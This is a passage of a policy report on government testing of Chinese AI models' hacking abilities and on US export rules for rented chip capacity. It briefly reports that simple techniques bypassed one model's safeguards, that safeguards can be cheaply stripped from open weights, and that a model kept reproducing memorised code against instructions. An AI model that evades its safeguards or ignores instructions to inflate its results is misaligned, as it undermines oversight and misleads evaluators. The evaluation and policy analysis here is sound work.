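Think tanks have complained for some time that the US government lacks staff and expertise. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan, Michaels and Withers wrote that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI, and that the government depends on them to share information voluntarily. They wanted Congress to fund CAISI properly and the White House to set up a working group on AI and national security. IFP recommends giving CAISI 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. It considers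 CAISI's independence more important than its size, and wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place staff inside frontier AI companies.

Both proposals were mainly about American developers. Evaluators who spend six months inside an American laboratory will be better at recognising what a foreign model can do, but a larger budget won't get them into a laboratory in Beijing. CAISI mostly has to wait until there is a foreign model it can use before it can evaluate one.

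### Government tests of Chinese models

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. In its first evaluation, published that September, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in November 2025. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, Kimi had a success rate of 40%, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. But Kimi was slightly ahead on one mathematics competition, with 93.1% to 91.8%.

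CAISI described its method most fully when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results it borrowed a technique from school examinations, which estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. In the formula, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

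p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converted the abilities to a points scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

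According to DeepSeek's own figures, its model was level with American models only two months old. The two sets of results differ because the benchmarks differ. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests. On two benchmarks kept private so that developers can't easily train for them, it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% in abstract reasoning, and 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% in moving software from one programming language to another.

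The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap between the two countries widening, while an independent index by the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. But CAISI committed to the benchmarks before seeing any results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its own set-up. These precautions make it unlikely that CAISI picked the tests that made DeepSeek look worst, but they don't show which mix of tests is right.

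Britain's AISI looked only at hacking. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, trailed the frontier by four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. For the new estimate, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

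GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best models released four months before it. On the simulated network it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The headline estimate fits DeepSeek V4 Pro less well. That model was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even at release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

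DeepSeek V4 Pro was two, five or eight months behind, depending on who measured it and what they tested. An official who hears that a foreign developer is "six months behind" needs to ask which capabilities were tested.

The two institutes also published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and four days before its planned deadline for publishing the weights. The testers gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and asked it to turn each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. On the simulated network that AISI had used before,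 Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody gave it a way in.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated its lag at around four months. CAISI has also been getting its results out at very different speeds:

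| Model | Launched | US government assessment | Time between | Estimated lag behind US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | No figure given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | A month at most | About 8 months overall |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 22 days | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, with AISI | 7 days | No figure given |
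| GLM-5.3 | Late August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | About 3 weeks | About 4 months in hacking |

The lags for GLM-5.2 are based on the dates of the American models CAISI (2026) compared it with, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

### What tests cannot show before release

During a training run, evaluators can test only the developer's previous model. Kimi K3 is about the best case an evaluator can hope for, because Moonshot AI offered the model as an online service before the planned release of its weights. Even then, the hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few evaluations, and their overall score for the model's hacking ability came from a single benchmark.

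Extrapolating from earlier models fails when capabilities jump. In April 2026, two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those gains. A few weeks later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 largely repeated them. In Anthropic's tests, it built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in such findings, but NIST's estimate of a four-month lag is consistent with them.

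An official who had assumed a four-month lag would therefore have been right about the date but could still have been badly surprised by what the models could do. Models four months behind the frontier were much less capable in early 2026 than in August, when they could already build complete attacks on their own.

Test scores can also be too low or too high. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Irregular, a private security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to, which makes a model look more skilled than it is. The simulated networks also had no defenders watching for intruders, so a success there is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-protected bank.

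Finally, a government can test only what the developer offers to the public. If a developer keeps its best model for its own research, or gives a special version to its country's armed forces, foreign evaluators will not see it. Compute records and intelligence may be the only evidence that such a model exists.

### Using the warning time

AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the clearest example. When the company announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to look for flaws in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws before GLM-5.3, a comparable open-weight model, arrived about five months later. The head start mattered because simple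 techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software then has to install it. A hospital or a water company may take months to do this, and an attacker can still use the flaw until the fix is installed. Government warnings are most useful at this stage, because CISA or its British counterpart can tell operators which fixes are urgent.

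Egan and her co-authors also suggested that CISA work with AI companies to update its instructions for handling incidents, that officials and companies rehearse together how they would respond to an attack, and that the AI industry have a seat in a planned centre for sharing information about threats. A later CNAS report, which the Chinese news site Huxiu published in translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), called on CISA to issue alerts and on the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese model release.

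CAISI's fastest result so far took a week and covered only a limited set of tests. Three days looks feasible only if the evaluators have their tests, staff and chips ready on the day of release. An early compute report could help them prepare. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented high-end chips, and it could reserve such chips in advance if it knew roughly when a model was coming. Developers sometimes give a little notice themselves. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and publicly explained why.

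Most of these defences are worth having whether or not anyone reports a training run, because criminals also use existing models. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A compute report helps a security agency plan by indicating when a new model may appear. If the agency knows that a capable open-weight model may appear in ten weeks, it can secure the most exposed systems first.

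### Whether to wait

A government that acts on a report usually reveals that it had one. If it only watches, the provider keeps its customer and goes on producing records. A customer that loses its account may do its next training run somewhere the government can't see. Mistakes also do less harm when the government is only watching. In the earlier example of a classifier that raises five false alarms for every real one, watching all sixty flagged customers takes staff time, while cutting them all off would hit about fifty companies that were doing something else.

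Most of those companies would also be doing nothing wrong. Foreign firms train models to translate, write software or recommend videos, which is lawful unless a specific rule forbids it. Even publishing a powerful model has benefits. AISI points out that organisations can run open-weight models without sending data to the developer, and that some safety research depends on access to the weights.

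Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, gives another reason to distrust the urge to act. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep concluding that China is about to win. Qian blames anxiety, which leads people to overreact to selective evidence and to mistake resources for useful capabilities. A compute report is evidence of resources, so officials who receive one are especially likely to make the second mistake.

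The case against waiting is that a government can't undo the training of a model or the publication of its weights. Once the weights are published, anyone may hold a copy, and the developer can no longer monitor users, ban dangerous ones or withdraw the model. The House committees say that a user can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Such models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

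The committees compare Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei. Congress received a warning about Huawei in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison supports early action, but mostly at home, such as finding out which American companies already use Chinese models. It doesn't show that Washington should have stopped Huawei from making the equipment.

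Egan and her co-authors also argue more against idleness than against monitoring. They call a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because safeguards take time to build. They recommend building safeguards early and having plans ready for quick action, which a government can do without intervening in a foreign training run.

The irreversibility argument is much stronger against waiting until the end of a training run. Suppose the exporter's monthly report reaches BIS in early April, a month into a 90-day run. If officials spend two weeks questioning the data centre and then a month on intelligence work, it will be mid-May, with about two weeks of training left. By then, taking away the developer's chips would achieve little. Officials who want to keep that option have to decide in April, probably with weaker evidence than they would like. If they wait longer, they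 can still prepare tests and warn critical infrastructure operators, but they will in effect have let the run finish.

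## Cutting off rented computing power

If officials decide to act before a foreign training run ends, the most direct step is to take away the chips it runs on. If the developer rents those chips, the provider can close the account in an afternoon without moving any hardware, and can reopen it if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. It is less clear whether a government can make the provider do this. A Malaysian company that rents out chips in Malaysia doesn't normally have to follow US government orders, and until November 2026 no BIS rule expressly limited which customers it could serve.

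### Renting what they could not buy

In October 2023 BIS barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule didn't expressly settle whether a chip that stays in Malaysia and does calculations for a customer in Shanghai is "for" that customer or for the Malaysian company that owns it. It appeared that Chinese companies could go on renting computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but as National Law Review remarks, nobody had much reason to smuggle hardware if they could apparently sell the computing power legally.

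The best-known case is INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought the chips for around $100 million. American rules barred INF Tech from buying such chips, but Indosat could buy them and rent them out.

National Law Review puts one of these racks at 2,592,000 TPP, so 32 racks come to about 83 million TPP. That is almost seven times the 12 million threshold in the remote access rule, which five racks would exceed. By the formula used earlier, the cluster would need 56 days to perform 10^25 FLOP and about a year and a half to reach 10^26. INF Tech's cluster was therefore well above the size at which BIS now wants a licence, but still small for a frontier developer.

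Estimates of the total are less certain. The Institute for Progress has estimated that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas rental. That share depends as much on the rest of China's supply as on the rentals, so calculating it requires estimates of how many chips Chinese factories will make, how many foreign chips will reach China legally or otherwise, and how much computing power a Huawei chip has relative to an Nvidia one. If Chinese factories make more chips than expected, the rented share falls even if rentals grow as planned. ChinaTalk's estimate for November 2026 was about a third of the compute best suited to training but about a fifth of all AI compute, so the share also depends on what counts as "advanced".

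If China's advanced compute doubles every year and suddenly falls by a third, it has to grow by a factor of 1.5 to recover, which takes log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 years, or about seven months. This is close to the six months in the title of ChinaTalk's article. Chinese developers would replace some of the lost chips, so the real delay would probably be shorter. But a developer that did all its training on rented chips could lose much more.

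### One data centre under the remote access rule

BIS (2026) announced the remote access rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. The licence requirement, in § 744.24 of the export regulations, depends on what the supplier knows about the data centre's customers. BIS decides on applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions apply.

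Take again the Malaysian data centre with 8,000 H100s, and suppose that a local company runs it. Its chips add up to about 127 million TPP, but BIS counts only the part that restricted companies can use. The operator's position therefore depends on its tenants:

| What the operator rents out | TPP for restricted companies | Licence for the operator under § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | 7.9 million | No |
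| The same, plus 300 to a Singapore start-up that trains a model for a Chinese bank | 12.7 million, if BIS adds the two together | Unclear |
| 400 to the subsidiary in Malaysia and 400 at a second site in Thailand | 12.7 million, if the sites are linked | Yes, if they are linked |
| 500 to the subsidiary at first, rising to 5,000 in spring 2027 | 79 million after the increase | Yes, for the change |
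| 5,000 to the subsidiary since 2025 | 79 million | Yes, by 17 February 2027 |
| 5,000 to the subsidiary, only for recommending videos | 79 million | No, if the exporter reports the arrangement |

**Headquarters.** The Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The start-up has no Chinese parent, but it counts because it trains a model for a Chinese company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it would count even if it only took part in the training.

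The ownership checks required of exporters go further than the headquarters test. A Chinese fund with a large minority stake in a Singapore company would show up in these checks even if the company fell outside the licence requirement. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Jones Day describes the licence requirement as covering companies that persons in these countries own or control, but BIS's summary mentions only headquarters and ultimate parents. A cautious operator would probably follow the broader reading until BIS clarifies the requirement.

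The 500 chips rented to the subsidiary are below the threshold of 12 million TPP, but adding the start-up's 300 brings the total just above it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not make clear whether an operator has to add up the capacity it provides to separate restricted customers. The answer matters most to operators with many small Chinese tenants, none of which could train a large model alone.

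The threshold also doesn't account for how long a tenant uses the chips. A tenant with 760 H100s exceeds it on the first day, while one with 700 never does, even though it could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, more than the European threshold for a high-impact model.

**Linked data centres.** Moving half of the tenant's chips to Thailand helps the operator only if the two sites operate separately. BIS treats data centres as linked if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the compute they provide to restricted customers from the rest. An operator that splits one Chinese tenant between unconnected sites may stay below the threshold, but the tenant can no longer easily use all its chips for a single training run, which is presumably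 what BIS wants.

Suppose the operator orders 1,000 more chips. Malaysia is one of five countries for which most buyers need a licence anyway. As in the 2024 draft, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so the exporter needs the operator's customer checks to show that it had no such knowledge. If the operator can't or won't provide them, this is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" under the text quoted in National Law Review, unless the exporter resolves the problem before shipping. That wording explains both descriptions law firms gave when the rule came out.

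Read literally, the requirement applies to any chips going to a data centre that already serves restricted companies above the threshold, whoever will use the new chips. An operator with a large Chinese tenant may therefore need a licence to buy chips for a Danish tenant. This gives operators a strong commercial reason to limit how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, or to serve them from separate buildings.

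**Later changes.** The operator has duties too, because a tenant can grow after the chips arrive. If the operator lets the subsidiary expand from 500 chips to 5,000 in spring 2027, BIS considers this change of use a transfer within Malaysia, and the operator itself needs a licence, even if the chips stay in their racks or somebody else imported them. An exporter that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this rule in advance, according to National Law Review and Jones Day, so the operator would struggle to claim later that it didn't know. The rule also covers chips in a server made in Taiwan or Malaysia. Export law often disregards a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but BIS has ruled out that exception here.

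**Services that already exist.** If the subsidiary has had its 5,000 chips since 2025, the operator has until 17 February 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that it must have obtained the licence by then, so an application filed in early February will probably be too late. This provision applies to a "significant volume of compute power". BIS has not defined that phrase, but WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12 million TPP threshold.

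**Recommenders.** The operator needs no licence if the subsidiary uses the chips only to recommend videos. Under the definition WilmerHale quotes, the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, so a tenant that also trains a language model on the chips doesn't qualify. But as described earlier, the two kinds of work look alike from outside, so the operator would need more than the tenant's promise to be sure.

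### Whether BIS can license a service

WilmerHale calls the new rule a significant exception to BIS's old advice that renting out computing capacity is not an export. BIS can answer that the rule regulates chips, which are clearly goods, according to their intended use. The strength of that answer depends on which transaction BIS wants to stop.

The argument is most convincing for new shipments. BIS has long been able to refuse an export because of what the buyer will do with the goods. An exporter that sends chips to Malaysia knowing that they will train a model for a Chinese company is supplying goods for a restricted purpose, even if the Chinese company never takes possession of them.

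The expanding tenant is a harder case because nobody ships anything. BIS relies on the export regulations' definition of an in-country transfer, which is a change in an item's end use or end user. BIS would argue that the operator now uses the chips for a restricted purpose, which is enough to meet the definition. The operator could reply that it still uses the chips for the same purpose, renting them out, and that only its customers have changed.

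BIS has the weakest case against a tenant that predates the rule and hasn't grown. The operator receives no new chips and changes nothing about the old ones, so it is hard to find a transfer. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not said which prohibition a licence would exempt the operator from. The penalty for missing the February deadline is "future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS may not need a prohibition, because it can make it hard for the operator to buy chips again. An operator that wants next year's chips will take this seriously, but it is more a threat about future trade than a legal power to end the service.

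Past shipments are also in dispute. BIS wants companies to disclose them under an older rule, § 744.23, which has a test of more than half of a data centre's compute. In the example, the subsidiary uses 5,000 of 8,000 chips, or 62.5%, so by BIS's reading, whoever supplied those chips for it in 2025 without a licence broke the law. INF Tech's suppliers could face the same question, though the answer would depend on what else the Indonesian data centre contained and what the suppliers knew.

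BIS had provided some of the basis for this a few months earlier. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence to receive advanced chips wherever it is, and dated the requirement to 17 November 2023. Some exporters had apparently wondered whether this requirement was suspended when BIS announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), it was not, because the requirement was older than the scheme. However, the guidance was about chips supplied to the subsidiary. Saying that the 2023 rule also covered chips supplied to someone else, who then rented them to the subsidiary, goes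 considerably further.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". National Law Review is openly sarcastic about them, because BIS is in effect announcing that a ban had existed for three years without anyone noticing. Companies have a reasonable defence, since American courts can refuse to uphold a penalty if an agency gave no fair warning of how it read its own rule, and BIS's published advice on cloud computing suggested the opposite reading. The defence is weaker for a supplier that knew a Chinese company had ordered the whole data centre for itself, because the October 2023 wording was at least broad enough that a careful lawyer would have asked whether it applied.

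BIS also weakened its own position by supporting the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale infers from this support that BIS thought it needed the bill. The inference is fair as a political point, but its legal force is limited because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, and American courts are wary of drawing conclusions from bills that have not passed.

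A court may take years to decide whether the rule is lawful. The rule rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most of BIS's work from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded the statute altogether, or wait for a penalty and contest that. But few operators that depend on American chips will want to be the test case, so until someone brings a challenge, most will probably comply even though the rule's legal basis is partly uncertain.

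### A clearer power to close accounts

Congress could settle much of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access in its own right, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* describes American controls as though they already applied regardless of location, but the bill had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate also has to pass it. If the Senate hasn't acted by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its supporters have to start again.

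The draft cloud rule of January 2024 would instead have allowed the Commerce Department to prohibit or limit accounts at American cloud companies. It could have done so for a particular foreign person, or for customers in a whole country if enough people there were using American cloud services for malicious hacking. This part of the draft was based on Trump's 2021 executive order, which required the department to consider first whether a ban would put American providers at a serious competitive disadvantage.

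| | Remote access rule | Remote Access Security Act | Draft cloud rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government controls | Chips for data centres that serve restricted companies | Remote access itself | Accounts with American cloud companies |
| Chips in the United States | Out of reach | Within reach, if BIS writes a rule | Within reach |
| Chips abroad | Within reach, whoever owns the data centre | Within reach, if BIS writes a rule | Only through American providers and their resellers |
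| Trigger | More than 12 million TPP | Left largely to BIS | Malicious hacking |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Passed by the House only | Apparently never final |

National Law Review explains that the remote access rule doesn't apply to chips in American data centres, because those chips have not been exported. Officials can therefore use the rule against a Chinese developer training a model in Malaysia, but not against the same developer in a Virginia data centre. The 2024 draft would have covered the Virginia case if officials could connect the customer to hacking. That would have been difficult if the developer had only trained a large model, since the model might be useful for hacking without anybody having used it that way.

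The 2024 draft would be the most convenient of the three for an official who wants to end service to one particular customer, because the official could order the provider to stop. The remote access rule works through suppliers, thresholds and licences, and is better suited to changing how a whole industry chooses its customers.

### How quickly a cut-off works

A provider can disconnect a tenant within hours, but the legal process takes longer. Operators with existing Chinese tenants have 90 days to obtain a licence, the same length as the training run in the earlier examples. A developer with 32,500 H100s that started on 19 November 2026, the day the rule took effect, could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP on the day of the deadline. Shipments already on their way had another 30 days to arrive under the old rules. The 90-day delay should matter less after February 2027, because operators will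 need a licence before they let a Chinese tenant grow past the threshold.

BIS has one faster option, which is to notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for specified goods because they might end up in a data centre that serves restricted companies. Such a letter requires no new rule or public comment, so BIS could send one within days of a compute report. It takes effect immediately for new shipments. If BIS used a letter to end a service already running on installed chips, it would again face the legal question of whether there is any transfer to license.

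How much a cut-off achieves depends on when it comes and on what chips the developer can find instead. Suppose that the developer with 32,500 H100s loses them and can replace only 10,000. It has saved a copy of the unfinished model, so it loses little of the work it has done:

| Day of the cut-off | Time left on the original chips | Time needed on 10,000 H100s | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 60 days | 195 days | About four and a half months |
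| Day 60 | 30 days | 98 days | About ten weeks |
| Day 80 | 10 days | 33 days | About three weeks |

These figures leave out the time to find the new chips and set them up, which could add weeks in each case. They also assume that the operator lets the developer take the unfinished model with it. An official might want to stop that, but nothing in the descriptions of the remote access rule suggests that an operator must keep a tenant's files, and a developer that expects to be cut off will have made copies elsewhere.

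A cut-off is easier to undo than most other responses. If officials have mistaken a recommender system for a language model, BIS can license the service and the tenant can resume from its last saved copy. But a company that has lost 5,000 chips overnight because of a mistake in Washington may prefer to rent from a provider that doesn't depend on Washington, and operators will expect other tenants to do the same. One mistaken suspension followed by a quick apology does limited harm, but repeated mistakes would be harder to undo because they would teach customers to avoid any data centre with American chips.

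### Enforcement abroad

BIS has to rely largely on documents from exporters and operators. It can't enter a data centre in Malaysia without the consent of the operator or the Malaysian government, and the operator itself counts how many chips each tenant uses. An operator that understates a Chinese tenant's share by half may never be caught unless a competitor, an employee or an intelligence agency reports it.

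An operator that plans to buy American chips every year would lose more by losing access to them than by losing almost any single customer. If it has all the chips it needs, or if one Chinese customer provides most of its income, it may prefer to keep the customer. DayOne in Johor, which has one dominant customer, would face a hard choice. The threat is also weaker towards the end of a chip's useful life, when the operator has already earned back its money.

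The Bureau of Industry and Security has tried to put pressure on governments as well as operators. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. Foreign persons involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving exports. The penalties on countries are serious for those that want to become regional data-centre hubs. But they are slow and punish a government for what a private operator did, so they are better at discouraging future evasion than at ending a training run that is under way.

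A determined developer can get around the rule without help from a lax host. It can split its run among sites, hide behind a shell company or, for now, rent computing power in the United States, where the provider is subject to American law and the authorities can see more. Cutting off a developer in Malaysia could therefore move it somewhere easier to watch, though it is more likely to move to a data centre in China.

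### The cost to other users

The rule affects many companies that are not training anything. BIS speaks mainly of stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models, but it also mentions running them, and the threshold covers both. A Chinese retailer that runs a customer-service chatbot for South-East Asia could exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP with no interest in frontier AI. That threshold equals about 760 H100s, which draw about 0.8 megawatts with their overhead, by the power figure used earlier. As recently as May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

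The burden also falls on customers with no link to China. An operator can't tell which tenants are Chinese-owned without asking all of them, and it now also has to ask what they do for their own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle the operator to this information, so it may have to renegotiate them. A start-up in Singapore may have to tell the operator who buys its models, which it might regard as a trade secret. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that lenders to data centres should also review their exposure. If BIS refuses a licence for the main tenant, the operator may be unable to repay its loans.

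A large operator can spread these costs over many customers, but a small one may find it simpler to turn away anyone with a Chinese connection, including companies it could legally serve. Banks have often reacted this way to money-laundering rules, because refusing a doubtful customer costs less than investigating one. The cut-off would then be broader than BIS has asked for, and no official would have decided on it or could easily reverse it.

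Case-by-case licensing lets BIS reduce some of this damage. BIS often attaches conditions to licences, and it could allow a Chinese tenant to stay if the operator caps the tenant's capacity, keeps detailed usage records and reports any work that looks like training. The retailer would keep its chatbot, and BIS would receive usage data that no American rule currently requires anyone to send it. Egan and Heim proposed a similar approach in 2023, preferring to monitor large customers rather than ban them. But BIS would need staff to read the records, and it would have to trust operators to report on tenants they depend on. The first decisions on existing services are due by 17 February 2027, and BIS has said little about how it will make them.

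## Restricting chips, named companies and market access

Closing a rental account won't work against a developer that owns its chips. A government can still make it harder for the developer to buy more chips, cut it off by name from American suppliers, prosecute people who supplied it illegally, or limit where it can sell the finished model. Each response depends on different facts, so a compute report that supports one may be useless for another.

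| What the report shows | Response it could support | What the response affects |
|---|---|---|
| A country imports far more chips than its own companies seem to use | A licence requirement for that country | Future shipments |
| A named organisation's work threatens national security, for example through ties to an army | Entity List designation | Future supplies to that organisation |
| Chips are not where the exporter's papers put them | Criminal investigation | The people who moved the chips |
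| The developer offers its model in the European Union | Enforcement of the AI Act | The model's release and sale |

The size of a training run has a direct legal effect only in Europe, where reaching 10^25 FLOP triggers extra duties. The American responses depend on where the chips went, who has them and how they got there.

### How a chip licence works

Before shipping, an exporter has to consider what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it and how they will use it, because any of these can create a licence requirement. For AI chips, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks mainly at total processing performance (TPP). In 2023 it added a limit on performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), this was meant to stop buyers from combining a larger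 number of small chips instead.

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. BIS controls them through its foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that this rule can cover goods made entirely abroad if they derive from American technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese server maker therefore needs the US government's permission to send H100s to a Malaysian company.

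Its chances depend largely on the presumption with which BIS starts its review. A&O Shearman and other law firms describe the position after November 2026 as follows:

| Destination | Licence needed for advanced chips? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | Yes | Presumption of denial, but case by case for some less powerful chips |
| Other D:5 countries, such as Russia and Iran | Yes | Presumption of denial |
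| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has approved the recipient and every user by name | Presumption of approval |
| Most other countries | Only if the user or the use is restricted | Depends on the restriction |

For the five countries in the third row, BIS considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and whether it cooperates with American investigators, according to National Law Review. BIS can therefore deny a Malaysian company's application because of the Malaysian government's record on either.

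The exemption for American-owned buyers gives them an advantage over local competitors, which have to apply and wait. It also means BIS loses the chance to stop a shipment before the chips leave, because it learns of exempt shipments from a monthly report afterwards. The exemption presumably rests on the idea that an American parent company has more to lose from breaking American law. Exempt buyers are still subject to the separate limit on renting to Chinese customers, which WilmerHale says has no exception for American operators.

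BIS can add countries to the five. If exporters' records showed a sudden rise in H100 shipments to the Philippines, officials could justify a licence requirement there without knowing who was using the chips. But smugglers can change routes faster than BIS can change its regulations, so a list expanded one country at a time will usually be out of date.

The arrangement for the UAE works by company rather than by country. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a rule of 10 July 2026 that moved the UAE into a more favourable country group but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips. Only recipients on a published list are exempt, including Emirati government agencies, subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies, and two Emirati AI companies. The two AI companies' approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)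 extends it or they "become US companies", a phrase the rule doesn't define. The arrangement involves investment as well as security, since BIS (2026) also noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

An advantage of a list of approved buyers is that BIS can act against one company without restricting the other buyers in the same country. If a compute report shows that an approved company is training a model for a Chinese developer, BIS can withdraw that company's approval.

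### Selling China the H200

Nvidia's H200 performs 16-bit operations at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory. BIS used to review applications to export such chips to China with a presumption of denial. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

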